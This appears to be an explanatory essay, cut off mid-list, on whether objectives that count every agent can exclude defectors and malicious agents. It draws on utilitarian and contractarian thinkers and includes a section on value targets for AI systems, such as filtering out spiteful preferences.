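# Can a cooperative objective that includes every agent exclude those who defect from it?

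## What does it mean for an objective to include every agent, and why are harmful agents a difficulty?

An inclusive objective is a goal or standard that gives weight to the interests or values of every agent. An agent is anything that acts on its own goals: a person, an animal, a group such as a firm or a state, or a machine. Philosophers and economists have proposed inclusive objectives as accounts of right and wrong, as tests for laws, and as terms on which parties with little in common might cooperate. Agents that harm others are a difficulty for all of these proposals.

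The best-known inclusive objective is that of classical utilitarianism, the sum of everyone's welfare, meaning how well each agent's life goes for that agent. Someone who applies it estimates how each possible action would affect each agent's welfare, adds up the effects and picks the action with the highest total. A unit of welfare counts the same whoever gets it.

Under a contract that all could accept, a rule passes only if each party has reason to agree to it, given what that party would have with no agreement. Benefits are not added up across people, so a large benefit to ninety-nine people cannot justify a rule that would ruin the hundredth. Farmers along a river have a contract of this kind if they agree to take turns using the water and all do better than they would without the agreement.

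A compromise among value systems covers more than welfare, since people care about things beyond their own lives. A woman may want a forest to stand long after she is dead. The parties to a compromise agree to promote some blend of everything they value. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argued that to get the full gains from such a trade, everyone should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of the utility functions of all collaborators, which is not necessarily all agents. A utility function is a numerical score for how much an agent wants each outcome. His scheme relies on superrational cooperation, in which agents cooperate, without contact or enforcement, because others who reason alike will probably choose alike.

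### Moral weight, say and access

Including an agent in an objective can mean giving it moral weight, a say, or access. An agent's moral weight is how much its interests count in the objective. Its say is its influence over what the objective is or how people apply it. Its access is its admission to the scheme's exchanges and shared goods, such as a market or an irrigation ditch.

Agents often have moral weight, access to society, or a say in its decisions without having all three. A newborn has full moral weight but no say in decisions. A foreign merchant may trade in a city for thirty years and never vote there. A prisoner has lost most of his access, and in some countries his vote, but his interests still count, so a warden who let him starve would commit a crime.

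Excluding an agent can therefore mean removing any of these, and a good reason for removing one may be a poor reason for removing another. Treating someone's pain as if it did not matter removes their moral weight, which is a much graver step than removing their access with a fence.

Moral weight can also vary among agents who all cooperate. Oesterheld gives the example of a millionaire and a beggar who want different things. Under equal weights, the millionaire would spend half her resources on the beggar's wishes and get little back, so she has no reason to cooperate. He leans towards weights that give each party the same expected gain, though he leaves the exact formula open.

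Who gets a say is just as contestable. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, proposed that the builders of a very advanced AI system should have it do what existing humans would want if they were idealised, to the extent that they would then want the same things. His proposal gives a say to every human and to no other agent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses it in an essay on how humans should treat agents with different values, and thinks this group is plausibly too small if humans already share the world with intelligent machines whose interests matter.

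### Agents that do harm

A defector is an agent that takes the benefits of a cooperative scheme while breaking its terms. The word describes an agent's conduct, not its values. A farmer who draws water from a shared ditch but never helps dig it may want much the same things as his neighbours.

An agent with harmful values has aims that it can fulfil only by harming others, but it may never act on them. A man who wants more than anything to watch people suffer is not a defector if he has never hurt anyone, pays his taxes and keeps every promise he makes.

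Harmful values are also different from merely strange ones. Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who are odd only in wanting to spend their own money on paperclips. He would regard a future in which nearly all resources went into paperclips as a catastrophic waste, but he does not think the sect wrongs anyone by wanting paperclips. He puts sadists who want to use their backyards as torture chambers in a different category.

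Some agents, such as a toddler with matches or a dog that bites, do harm without being responsible for it. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, observes that children on a playground are agents whom we hesitate to hold morally responsible, and that dogs at play may also be agents of some sort without being moral agents. Some adults are harder to classify. Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, calls an agent morally competent if she can respond to moral considerations, and philosophers disagree about whether an agent without that competence is open to blame. The psychopath is a disputed case because he may lack moral competence but acts deliberately, as responsible agents do.

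One agent can fit more than one description. A burglar, for example, may also enjoy frightening the people he robs. The distinctions matter because different measures work on different agents. A sanction is a penalty, short of expulsion, that others impose on an agent for breaking a rule. It may well deter a burglar, but a toddler won't understand it, and it doesn't apply to a man who has broken no rule.

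### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why someone would defect from a scheme that benefits them. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom can shorten his own sentence by confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives another example with the same structure. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each likes the other's colour better. Each would also rather have two caps than one, and either cap rather than none. Each must choose whether to give their cap to the other or keep it.

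Say that a player's original cap is worth 1 to that player and the other cap is worth 2.

| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | Bill 2, Rose 2 | Bill 0, Rose 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | Bill 3, Rose 0 | Bill 1, Rose 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Rose keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and nothing by giving. So he does better to keep his cap whatever she does, and the same is true for her. Both keep their caps and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by giving.

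Any game has this structure if its payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S. T is the temptation, the payoff to a player who defects alone. R is the reward for joint cooperation, P is the punishment for joint defection, and S is the "sucker" payoff to a player who cooperates alone. Here T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

The dilemma only requires Bill and Rose each to rank their own outcomes. Adding up their welfare requires a common scale, and on such a scale defection can sometimes raise the total. In the table, the total falls from 4 when both cooperate to 3 when one defects and 2 when both do. But if a pair of caps were worth 5 to either player instead of 3, the payoffs would still have the right order (5 > 2 > 1 > 0), and the total with one defector would be 5, higher than the 4 from mutual cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists sometimes add a condition, R ≥ ½(T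 + S), which prevents a lone defector from gaining more than its victim loses.

In another version of the game, players can also opt out, for a payoff between P and R. Defection is then no longer the best reply to every move, because the best reply to defection is to opt out.

### The objection and the reply

Critics argue that inclusive objectives face a dilemma over violent agents. An objective that leaves them out is not inclusive, because somebody has decided who counts. If it includes them, their aims become part of the objective, and the other members must serve those aims at least to some extent, even members who joined for protection from cruel people.

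Including every agent makes it hard to avoid the problem of harmful ones. Carlsmith considers the ideal of a "universal compromise will", a combination of everyone's preferences. He sees why it attracts people who dislike imposing their own arbitrary wishes on the world, but he concludes that the pure version fails, particularly because of sadists. He reports that Yudkowsky ran into the same problem with his own proposal, since so many living people might want suffering slaves that the idealised common will of humanity would approve of slavery. Yudkowsky has also worried about animals, such as a parasitic wasp that, if someone empowered it, might simply want to lay its eggs inside everyone.

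Excluding agents because of their values is also dangerous. If we can justify denying a machine any say because its values would make the future worse by our lights, we can justify denying many humans a say for the same reason. Carlsmith points out that, taken to its limit, this logic could lead the people who build such a system to empower only themselves.

The defenders reply that the violent are defectors, and that a scheme's own terms can allow it to restrain defectors. The violent enjoy the safety, trade and trust that other people maintain, while breaking the rules that make those things possible. Other people are injured as a result and have to spend money on locks and guards. An objective that counts everyone has to count these losses too, so it can recommend keeping the violent away from others while still counting their interests. The same rule applies to the people who enforce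 it. Carlsmith similarly holds that violence and coercion can be justified in defending a society's basic norms against "aggressors and defectors", but not in competing with law-abiding agents who happen to prefer other things.

This seems right about burglars. It is less clear how the reply helps with the cruel man who keeps every agreement, since he has broken no terms, or with the toddler, who never understood them. (The economist John Harsanyi instead left antisocial preferences out of the sum altogether.) Carlsmith also concedes that drawing the lines will probably require values that not every agent shares, so the reply does not offer a perfectly neutral standard.

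### Three farmers and a raider

An example shows how far the reply can go when the objective is the sum of all agents' welfare. Three farmers and a raider live in a valley. In peacetime they trade with one another, and each has 10 units of welfare. A raid lowers each farmer's welfare by 4 and raises the raider's by 6. The farmers can build a fence, which lowers each farmer's welfare by 1 and leaves the raider with 9, because the raider can no longer trade with them.

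| | Each farmer | Raider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Raid that gains the raider 6 | 6 | 16 | 34 |
| Fence | 9 | 9 | 36 |
| Raid that gains the raider 15 | 6 | 25 | 43 |

Peace is better than either the smaller raid or the fence. But if the raider will not keep the peace, the farmers must choose between the smaller raid, with a total of 34, and the fence, with a total of 36, so the fence is better. As the defenders said was possible, the raider loses its access but keeps its moral weight, because its welfare counts in full on every line of the table.

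(Why not pay the raider to stay at home? If each farmer handed over 2, the raider would have its 16 and the total would be back at 40. But this only works with a raider that keeps a bargain once it has the money, and the supposition is that this one does not.)

The economist Gary Becker (1968) used this method in *Crime and Punishment*, where he defined the net damage from crime as the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders. For the smaller raid that is 12 − 6 = 6, the difference between 40 and 34. He also explained that theft does more than transfer wealth, because thieves use up time and equipment and run risks, which are real costs to society. In a later lecture, Becker said he should have added what potential victims spend on protecting themselves, which in the valley means the farmers' work on the fence.

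Now suppose that the raider gains 15 and the farmers still lose 12. The total is 43, which is higher than the total with the fence and even the total with peace, so maximising the sum means choosing the raid. The net damage under Becker's formula is 12 − 15, or −3. David Friedman (1981) makes the general argument that a crime is desirable on net if it benefits the criminal by more than its total social cost.

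If the raider gains g, the total after a raid is 28 + g. This is higher than the total under peace only when g is above 12, but higher than the total with the fence whenever g is above 8. Between those values, the raid does net harm but the fence would do more, so farmers who went by the total would have to put up with being robbed. With a gain of 10, for example, the total is 38 after a raid, 40 under peace and 36 with the fence.

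One way out is to stop counting what the raider gains by raiding. Miceli (2021), in *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?*, traces the long dispute over this proposal. George Stigler asked in 1970 what evidence there was that society places any positive value on the pleasure someone gets from murder or arson. Friedman later answered that if we begin by sorting people into the deserving and the undeserving, we assume our conclusions. Miceli largely sides with those who count the gains. He argues that who is the "offender" and who is the "victim" depends on how the law has assigned rights, and that some lawbreakers, such as those who engage in civil disobedience, may be protesting against that assignment.

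A milder version would multiply the raider's welfare by some fraction w. For the raid that gains 15, the fence then gives the higher total when 27 + 9w is greater than 18 + 25w, that is, when the raider's welfare counts for less than 9/16 as much as a farmer's. But this takes away some of the raider's moral weight as well as access, and the defenders had claimed that they could exclude the raider without reducing that weight.

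## When everyone's preferences are added up, must cruel ones count?

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, thought that cruel preferences must count. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he considered a man who acts from malice or cruelty, for the pleasure of seeing an adversary in pain. Bentham called this pleasure wretched. He thought it may be faint and short, and is always impure, meaning that pain is likely to follow it. But he held that until some harm follows from it, the pleasure is "as good as any other that is not more intense".

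Bentham could count the tormentor's pleasure without recommending cruelty because he also counted the victim's pain, which is usually much larger. A legislator who follows him will therefore normally stop the tormentor, but only because the pain outweighs the pleasure.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published in 1971), John Rawls objected that if people enjoy discriminating against one another, a utilitarian has to weigh that enjoyment by its intensity, like any other. In Rawls's own theory, people choose the principles of their society in an "original position", without knowing what they will want. He argued that they would choose equal liberty. Someone who later finds that he enjoys seeing others with less liberty has "no claim whatever to this enjoyment", because it depends on breaking a principle he would have accepted. The enjoyment therefore has no value, and nobody needs to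 show that something else outweighs it.

Rawls did not think that this alone refuted utilitarianism. Every theory of justice limits what people may want, and utilitarians also discourage desires that would lower the total. He objected that they cannot tell which desires would do so without knowing a good deal about the circumstances.

### Harsanyi's exclusion

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to remain a utilitarian without counting cruel preferences, and he explained how in his essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He was a preference utilitarian, meaning he added up how far people get what they want, not how much pleasure they feel. His basic principle, "preference autonomy", was that what is good or bad for a person ultimately depends only on that person's own wants.

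He first corrected for the foolish things people want when they are misinformed or upset. He counted their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state to choose. This already removes some hateful preferences. Villagers who want a man to suffer because they wrongly believe he poisoned their well would mostly stop wanting it if they knew the truth.

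But some people know all the facts and still like hurting others. Harsanyi therefore added a second filter, which excludes "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". The ill-willed person stays in the moral community, but we ignore his hostile preferences when we define what is good for society. His other interests, such as relief from hunger or back pain, still count as much as anyone's.

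Harsanyi excluded cruel preferences because he thought our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy. No amount of goodwill towards X can oblige me to help X hurt Y out of sheer malice.

That is surely true, but it doesn't justify excluding cruel preferences. I also have goodwill towards Y, and perhaps the only reason I needn't help X is that Y would lose more than X would gain. This is Bentham's reason, and it doesn't apply when X would gain more. Harsanyi needs the stronger claim that X's cruel wish gives me no reason at all to satisfy it. Suppose X wants to watch, again and again, a film of an accident that killed strangers a century ago. Letting him watch it hurts nobody. Someone who wished X well might find his taste repellent and still help him watch it.

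Harsanyi's own best-known argument for utilitarianism also makes the exclusion look odd. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng restates and defends that argument in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999). To judge between two societies impartially, you imagine that you have an equal chance of being anyone in them, and you judge each position by the tastes of the person who holds it, not by your own. A rational chooser would pick the society with the highest sum of utilities. But you might turn out to be the sadist and have his tastes, so his satisfaction counts in full toward the sum.

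As a preference utilitarian, Harsanyi could defend excluding malicious preferences by saying that preference autonomy only settles what is good for a person, whereas the exclusion concerns what the rest of us owe that person. This is consistent, but it means he is no longer maximising the sum of what is good for each person. Sen and Williams make the general point in their introduction that someone who gives satisfactions more or less importance according to what they are about has given up welfarism, and so utilitarianism as well. Welfarism is the view that only individual utilities matter in judging a state of affairs. In a footnote, Harsanyi mentioned the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we only have to respect other people's legitimate interests. On that view, the exclusion of malice is one case of a general rule. But Harsanyi regretted that Nelson gave no clear formal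 test of which interests are legitimate. He thought a satisfactory theory of what separates legitimate interests from illegitimate ones would be a major step forward, and left the problem for another occasion.

Harsanyi was a rule utilitarian, so he could also have argued for excluding malice by judging the exclusion as a moral rule. He judged such rules by how much utility they would produce if everybody knew them and utilitarians followed them. He defended keeping promises in this way, since people who can rely on promises will do useful things for one another. A rule that malice counts for nothing might pass the same test, because it would give people less reason to nurse or exaggerate their grudges. He did not make this argument, which would have depended on facts about how people respond. As he presents it, the exclusion is an extra moral premise, quite close to the one Rawls used against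 utilitarians.

### What malice does to the sum

Some algebra makes it clear why a utilitarian might want such a premise. Let wᵢ be agent i's own welfare. Let aᵢⱼ be how much i cares about j's welfare compared with i's own, so that it is positive for kindness, negative for malice and zero for indifference. Agent i's utility is then

uᵢ = wᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼwⱼ,

where the sum runs over everyone except i. Now add up the utilities of all the agents and collect the terms that contain j's welfare. It appears in j's own utility with a coefficient of 1, and again in the utility of each person who cares about j, for good or ill. So the total is

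Σ uᵢ = Σ wⱼ(1 + Σ aᵢⱼ),

where the inner sum runs over everyone except j. The bracket is the weight that j's welfare gets in the total.

Suppose that eleven people each hate j enough to give j's welfare a weight of −0.1, and that nobody else has feelings about j either way. The total weight on j's welfare is then 1 − 1.1, or −0.1. If the eleven do something that lowers j's welfare by 10 units and leaves their own unchanged, j's utility falls by 10, each of theirs rises by 1, and total utility rises by 1.

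| Attitudes towards j | Weight of j's welfare | Change in the total if j loses 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares | 1 | −10 |
| Five people at −0.1 | 0.5 | −5 |
| Ten people at −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eleven people at −0.1 | −0.1 | +1 |
| Eleven people at −0.1 and a mother at +0.5 | 0.4 | −4 |

None of the eleven hates j very much. Each would give up at most 1 unit of welfare to take 10 from j. If each of n people has a coefficient of −c towards j, the weight on j's welfare becomes negative once n exceeds 1/c, so 1,001 people at −0.001 are enough. In a country of millions, a dislike too faint for anyone to act on would be enough. Once the weight is negative, every unit j loses raises the total, so maximising the sum means making j's life as bad as possible.

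Setting the negative coefficients to zero returns j's weight to 1, so the same act lowers the total by 10. The eleven still count, because each wᵢ stays in the sum and only their hostile terms are removed. This formalizes Harsanyi's idea of a divided personality.

But Harsanyi's 1977 filter protects only people who are hated. It leaves the positive coefficients in place, and they distort the sum too. A man with five friends who each care about him at +0.2 has a weight of 2, while a man with no friends has a weight of 1. A hospital with one dose of a drug would have to give it to the popular man unless the friendless man would gain more than twice as much.

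### Dropping kindness along with malice

Ng objects to both distortions because they count some people more than once. In his example, person 1 cares only about himself, while person 2 gives person 1's welfare half the weight of their own. One policy gives them welfare of 2 and 7, and another gives them 6 and 2. The welfare totals are 9 and 8, so the first policy is better. But the utility totals are 10 and 11, which favors the second policy, because person 1's welfare counts one and a half times. Ng compares this to laws against child neglect, which he says should ensure that a child's welfare counts as much as the parents', not more.

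Ng had made the same argument about himself in an earlier paper, *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (1990), where he writes his utility as his own welfare plus some fraction of everyone else's. If other people's welfare already counts as much as his own, he sees no reason to count his partial concern for them as well.

The argument applies equally to malice. When eleven people hate j, the sum contains j's welfare twelve times, once from j and eleven times from them. If we drop every coefficient, kind or hostile, each person has a weight of 1, and nobody has to decide which wishes are wicked. This is an advantage for an inclusive objective, because agents with different values may well disagree about wickedness but could all accept a rule against double counting.

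The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had drawn a similar line in the 1970s, between what people want for themselves and their "external" preferences about which goods and opportunities should go to others. Sen and Williams give the example of Mr A, who does not want to read a certain book and wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. A utilitarian who counts the stronger wish lets A help decide what B reads. According to Ng, by 1995 Harsanyi had also come to believe that all external preferences should be excluded, including kind ones.

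Dworkin doubted that anyone could apply such a filter. Riley (2008) describes the disagreement between Dworkin and Harsanyi in *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism*. A man who is prejudiced against black people may intensely want to live on a street without them. He can present this as a preference about his own surroundings, and Dworkin thought the personal and external parts of such a wish were often impossible to separate. This was one of his reasons for rejecting utilitarianism as unfair. Harsanyi replied in 1992 that a utilitarian can refuse to count certain choices because of their content, even when the two parts are inseparable. But this requires an account of which contents are unacceptable, and Harsanyi's 1977 essay had put off the similar question of which interests are legitimate. Riley doubts that utilitarians can consistently exclude preferences this way while they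 treat all satisfactions as the same in quality. He prefers a version of John Stuart Mill's theory, in which the satisfactions connected with justice are of a higher kind and take priority over any amount of the others.

In a 1986 essay, the political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering" preferences. He distinguished filters on what goes into a social choice from filters on what comes out. A constitution that forbids torture is a filter on what comes out. It rules out one outcome that the sum might favour, but hatred of j still enters the sum and can harm j in other decisions. Suppose a council has to put a rubbish tip beside j's house or k's, and either site is lawful. The eleven people who hate j will decide the outcome, even if k would barely notice the tip. A filter on what goes in prevents this by keeping their hatred out of the sum.

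R. M. Hare, another utilitarian, was reluctant to discard any preference, though Riley notes that he struggled with the question. Hare thought that to make a moral judgement you have to imagine yourself in the place of everyone it affects, including the sadist, with their wishes instead of your own.

He therefore has to rely, as Bentham did, on victims losing more than their tormentors gain. This assumption can fail when the tormentors are numerous, as with the eleven people who hate j.

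### Cruelty that brings real enjoyment

Ng excludes only some of the effects that one person's welfare has on another. He distinguishes caring about someone's welfare from having feelings about it. To show that people can care without any gain in happiness, Ng imagines a devil who gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives you 999 trillion and everyone else a pleasant life. You will remember nothing afterwards, so guilt cannot reduce your happiness. Ng thinks most people would press the second button and accept slightly less happiness. A purely malicious person could likewise give up a little happiness to make strangers suffer, even without ever learning that they had suffered.

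Ng leaves out bare preferences like these but counts feelings. Suppose one of two people has to die, and they differ only in that one has no close friends and the other has a large family who would grieve for her. Most people would hope the second survives. Ng agrees, because the family's grief is suffering in its own right, so counting it does not count her welfare twice. He criticises Dworkin's filter because it would disregard a mother's sorrow at the death of her child.

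By the same reasoning, Ng has to count a sadist's pleasure. If the eleven enjoy j's suffering rather than merely wanting it, and each gains 0.1 units of happiness for every unit j loses, then they gain 11 between them when j loses 10. Total happiness rises by 1, as total utility did before. Counting welfare instead of preferences excludes malice that brings no pleasure, but not the more familiar kind that does.

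| | Malicious wishes | Kind wishes | Enjoyment of another's pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi in 1977 | Out | In | Out |
| Dworkin's filter | Out | Out | Out |
| Ng | Out | Out | In |
| Hare | In | In | In |

Ng does say that in practice we may have to disregard many external preferences, even when they affect people's happiness, because counting them would be difficult and have bad side effects. A government that made allowances for sadists would probably end up with more of them. This is a good reason for a law, but Ng still accepts Bentham's principle. Anyone who thinks j should be safe however many people would enjoy his pain must agree with Rawls that some enjoyment has no value, and so give up the idea that all welfare counts.

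Even a filter on malice would not deal with every harmful agent. The raider in the valley wants the farmers' goods and may not care whether they suffer. If so, its coefficients towards them are zero, and the filter leaves its gain of 15 in the sum. The reply about defectors did not cover the cruel man who keeps every agreement. The filter does apply to him, because it depends on what he wants, not what he has done.

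### Envy and retribution

Harsanyi listed envy alongside sadism, but envy is often mixed with a fair complaint. A woman who learns that a colleague earns more for the same work may want the gap closed, and may even prefer a pay cut for the colleague to no change. In the algebra, her coefficient towards the colleague is negative, just like a bully's. Deleting it may also delete a complaint about injustice. A utilitarian could answer that a sum of welfare will still reflect the injustice through her lower income and her discouragement, but that sum may not capture everything she objects to.

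Deleting the negative coefficient can also give an envious person extra weight. Suppose that Ann dislikes being worse off than Ben, so that whenever he is ahead her utility is wₐ − 0.1(w_b − wₐ), which equals 1.1wₐ − 0.1w_b. If we remove only the negative term, Ann's welfare counts for 1.1, while the welfare of someone who doesn't care how Ben is doing counts for 1. To avoid this, the filter would also have to reset Ann's own coefficient to 1.

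On Ng's approach, envy counts to the extent that it hurts, and that hurt counts as much as any other. Ng imagines two happy peoples, one rich and one poor, who live on planets light years apart. If they learned of each other, the poor would be miserable at their relative poverty and the rich at being unable to help. Nobody would gain, so he concludes that the knowledge would be bad. His approach also gives a society of bitterly envious people a reason to tax the rich even if it burns the money, a result that Harsanyi's filter would avoid.

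Wishes for retribution are harder still. The parents of a murdered girl may want her killer to suffer, and unlike the villagers with the well, they may have all the facts right. Harsanyi's list includes resentment, so he would presumably exclude their wish. The killer's suffering in prison would then count only as a harm, which only benefits such as deterrence and public safety could justify. Many utilitarians accept this. But the parents do not see themselves as malicious. They would not want an innocent man to suffer, and they may see their wish as a demand of justice rather than enjoyment of someone's pain for its own sake.

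A single coefficient cannot express that difference, because it measures how much the parents want the killer to suffer, not why. One could make the coefficient depend on what the other person has done and exclude only unprovoked hostility. But then somebody has to judge who deserved what before adding up the preferences, so the sum alone no longer determines whom it is right to harm. Ng would count any relief the parents feel, but not the mere wish that the killer suffer. He also notes that people sometimes pursue revenge even though it makes them less happy and benefits no one else. He classes this as irrational unless they didn't know it would make them less happy.

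### Two proposals for AI systems

The designers of an AI system that serves many people face the same choice. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a new way of designing such systems so that they remain beneficial to humans. In a later summary of this approach, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he explains that machines should pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. He wants them to respond to human values and needs "whatever they are".

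Russell (2019) does make an exception in slides for a talk. He lists nastiness among the ways in which real people are awkward to serve, and his remedy is to "zero out negative-altruism preferences", such as sadism, pride and envy. Negative altruism is a negative coefficient in the algebra above, so Russell is instructing a machine to apply Harsanyi's exclusion. This protects j from the eleven. If the machine keeps the positive coefficients, it will also favour people with many friends.

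A machine has to infer the coefficients from what people do, and Russell's slides describe people as irrational and swayed by their emotions. Suppose a man objects to his neighbour's plan for a second storey. He may be worried about losing light, or he may hate to see her get something he can't afford, or both. The machine would have to separate these motives, which Dworkin thought was often impossible. If it disregards envy as readily as sadism, it may also ignore the woman who wants equal pay.

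Hostile preferences can also affect an AI system's own goals. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, considers how a system might become spiteful during training, with the preferences of its human trainers as one possible source. The suggested remedies include filtering out human feedback that could select for spite, and not rewarding systems for doing better than their rivals in tasks with several agents. The Center acknowledges that a less spiteful system might be easier for others to exploit, but does not currently think this makes the remedies harmful overall.

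In *Coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI system should act on the idealised wishes that humans share, and he did not treat malice as a special case. Much cruelty might disappear once people knew more and thought faster, as it might under Harsanyi's test of true preferences. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, adds that the result need not be a majority vote. A few people who care strongly can outweigh many who care weakly, so a minority devoted to animals could protect them from a majority who would gain little by hurting them.

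But most people might have a great deal to gain, as in Yudkowsky's worry about slavery, which Arbital calls the "selfish bastards" problem. In Arbital's version, 90% of humanity would value owning artificial people so highly that their preference would override even a passionate minority's. Setting negative coefficients to zero would not help much, since many owners might want service and status and not care whether their slaves suffer. The system also doesn't consult the slaves' wishes, so in the algebra a slave's welfare would have a weight of Σ aᵢⱼ, without the 1 that every member gets, and would matter only as far as members cared about it.

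Arbital suggests a procedure for this case:

1. The system works out what all living humans would want, ignoring any worry they might have about a later check.
2. It works out what the project's contributors would want, weighted by how much they contributed, and uses this only for a yes or no to the first result.
3. If the answer is no, it repeats the first step, but discards those parts of people's idealised wills that would act without any concern for others if they had unchecked power.
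4. The contributors' idealised will gives a yes or no to the new result. If the answer is no again, the system shuts down safely and its builders reconsider.

The third step removes a say in the objective, and it excludes more than Harsanyi does because it covers indifference as well as malice. Arbital defends it as a kind of poetic justice. If Alice demands a say for the part of her that would disregard everyone else, the builders can answer that, by her own standard, they may disregard that part of her. But the contributors get a veto that nobody else has. Limiting them to a yes or no reduces the temptation to write their own wishes into the future, but someone who distrusts them has little protection against them.

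Cruel people can also gain power through the method used to combine everyone's wishes. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's criticism of one such method, in which people bargain and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the talks fail. If 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good, then the gamble is worth about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to the other 99%. That is worse than no future at all, so the 1% could claim nearly all the resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough to reject random dictatorship as the starting point for bargaining.

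The answer to Alice resembles the reply that defectors have no complaint when others restrain them, but Alice may never have defected from any agreement. The procedure would take away part of her say because of what she would do with unchecked power, even if she has never had any power.

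## Does an agent that breaks the terms of cooperation lose its claim on them?

If a society's rules rest on an agreement, its members can argue that someone who breaks the agreement loses his claim to its benefits, without showing that excluding him raises total welfare. But contract theorists, the philosophers who take this view, disagree about how much he loses.

Thomas Hobbes took up the question in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He imagined a "Foole" who believes there is no such thing as justice. The Foole makes agreements because he gains from them, but he thinks it reasonable to break one whenever he would gain more by doing so. If his neighbours have already brought in his harvest, he sees no reason to help with theirs.

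Hobbes replied that the Foole is risking his life. Where no common power keeps people in check, nobody can stay safe by his own strength or wit, so everyone depends on allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can expect no protection except his own. No group that unites for defence will take him in "but by the error of them that receive him". Even if he gets lucky, he was foolish to take the risk.

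On this account, the Foole loses other people's help and protection. They need not punish him, only stop relying on him, though Hobbes thought a man cast out this way would perish. But elsewhere in the chapter, Hobbes says we ought to pardon offenders who repent and give some security for the future.

Hobbes's reply works best against someone who cheats often or is open about his views. It is weaker against someone who sees a single chance to cheat in secret and tells no one. Hobbes thought it unreasonable to count on other people's mistakes, but sometimes the chance of discovery is low.

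John Locke thought that people had rights under a law of nature even before they formed governments. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he wrote that someone who breaks this law declares himself to live by a rule other than "reason and common equity", and so becomes dangerous to mankind. Locke considered the crime a trespass against the whole species, so anyone, including people the offender has not harmed, may restrain him and punish him severely enough to make him repent and to deter others. In the next chapter, he wrote that people may kill a violent aggressor for the same reason they may kill a wolf or a lion, because he follows no law but force.

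Locke thought that an offender keeps some rights. He accepted only reparation and restraint as reasons for harming an offender, and he wanted punishments to be in proportion to crimes. Later in the treatise, he says that a traveller may kill a highwayman who attacks him but may not take the highwayman's money, because the attacker has forfeited his life and not his goods. This distinction makes sense because killing the highwayman may be the only way to stop the attack, whereas taking his money would not stop it. Locke also thought that an aggressor's wife and children keep their claim on his property, since they did no wrong.

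Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that every wrongdoer who attacks the rights of society becomes a rebel and a traitor. By breaking society's laws, he argued, the wrongdoer ceases to be a member and makes war on it, so the state may exile him for breaking the contract or kill him as a public enemy.

Rousseau then qualified this in the same chapter, denying that a state may execute anyone it could safely keep alive, even as an example. Earlier in the book, he had said that enemy soldiers who surrender become simply men again and that nobody has a right to take their lives, and an imprisoned convict seems to be in much the same position.

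Rousseau's account also fits small offences badly. A man who smuggles brandy takes an unfair share of what other people's taxes pay for, but he may still keep his promises, serve on juries and rescue drowning children. He has broken one term of cooperation, and it is hard to see why that should free everyone else from all their obligations to him.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to improve on Hobbes's reply to the Foole, who asks of each agreement whether keeping it benefits him. Gauthier asked instead what kind of person it is advantageous to be, and compared two. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever serves him best given what he expects others to do, so he keeps an agreement only when doing so is to his advantage. A constrained maximiser will do her part in a joint plan even when she could gain more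 by cheating.

Mintoff (1993) explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* how a constrained maximiser decides whether to cooperate. She estimates how likely the others are to cooperate and works out what she can expect to get if she cooperates too. She cooperates only if this is more than she would get if nobody did. If she believes the others are straightforward maximisers, she protects herself by acting like one.

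She also insists on terms that are close to fair. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) describes how Gauthier contrasts this "narrow" compliance with "broad" compliance, which means accepting any deal that is slightly better for her than no cooperation. Other people would soon learn to offer a broadly compliant person very little. So on Gauthier's view, an agent that turns down a lopsided deal is not a defector.

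Suppose a player in a prisoner's dilemma gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 if both players cooperate, 1/3 if neither does, and 0 if the other player exploits him. Suppose also, for now, that everyone can tell which kind of maximiser everyone else is. Constrained maximisers then cooperate only with one another. A straightforward maximiser always gets 1/3, because no one gives him the chance to cheat. A constrained maximiser gets 2/3 with her own kind and 1/3 with everyone else, so she does better if she meets at least one other constrained maximiser.

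Gauthier knew that real people are harder to read. He called them "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guesswork but not with certainty. A straightforward maximiser can then sometimes pass for an honest partner. Whether it pays to be constrained depends on three quantities:

- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
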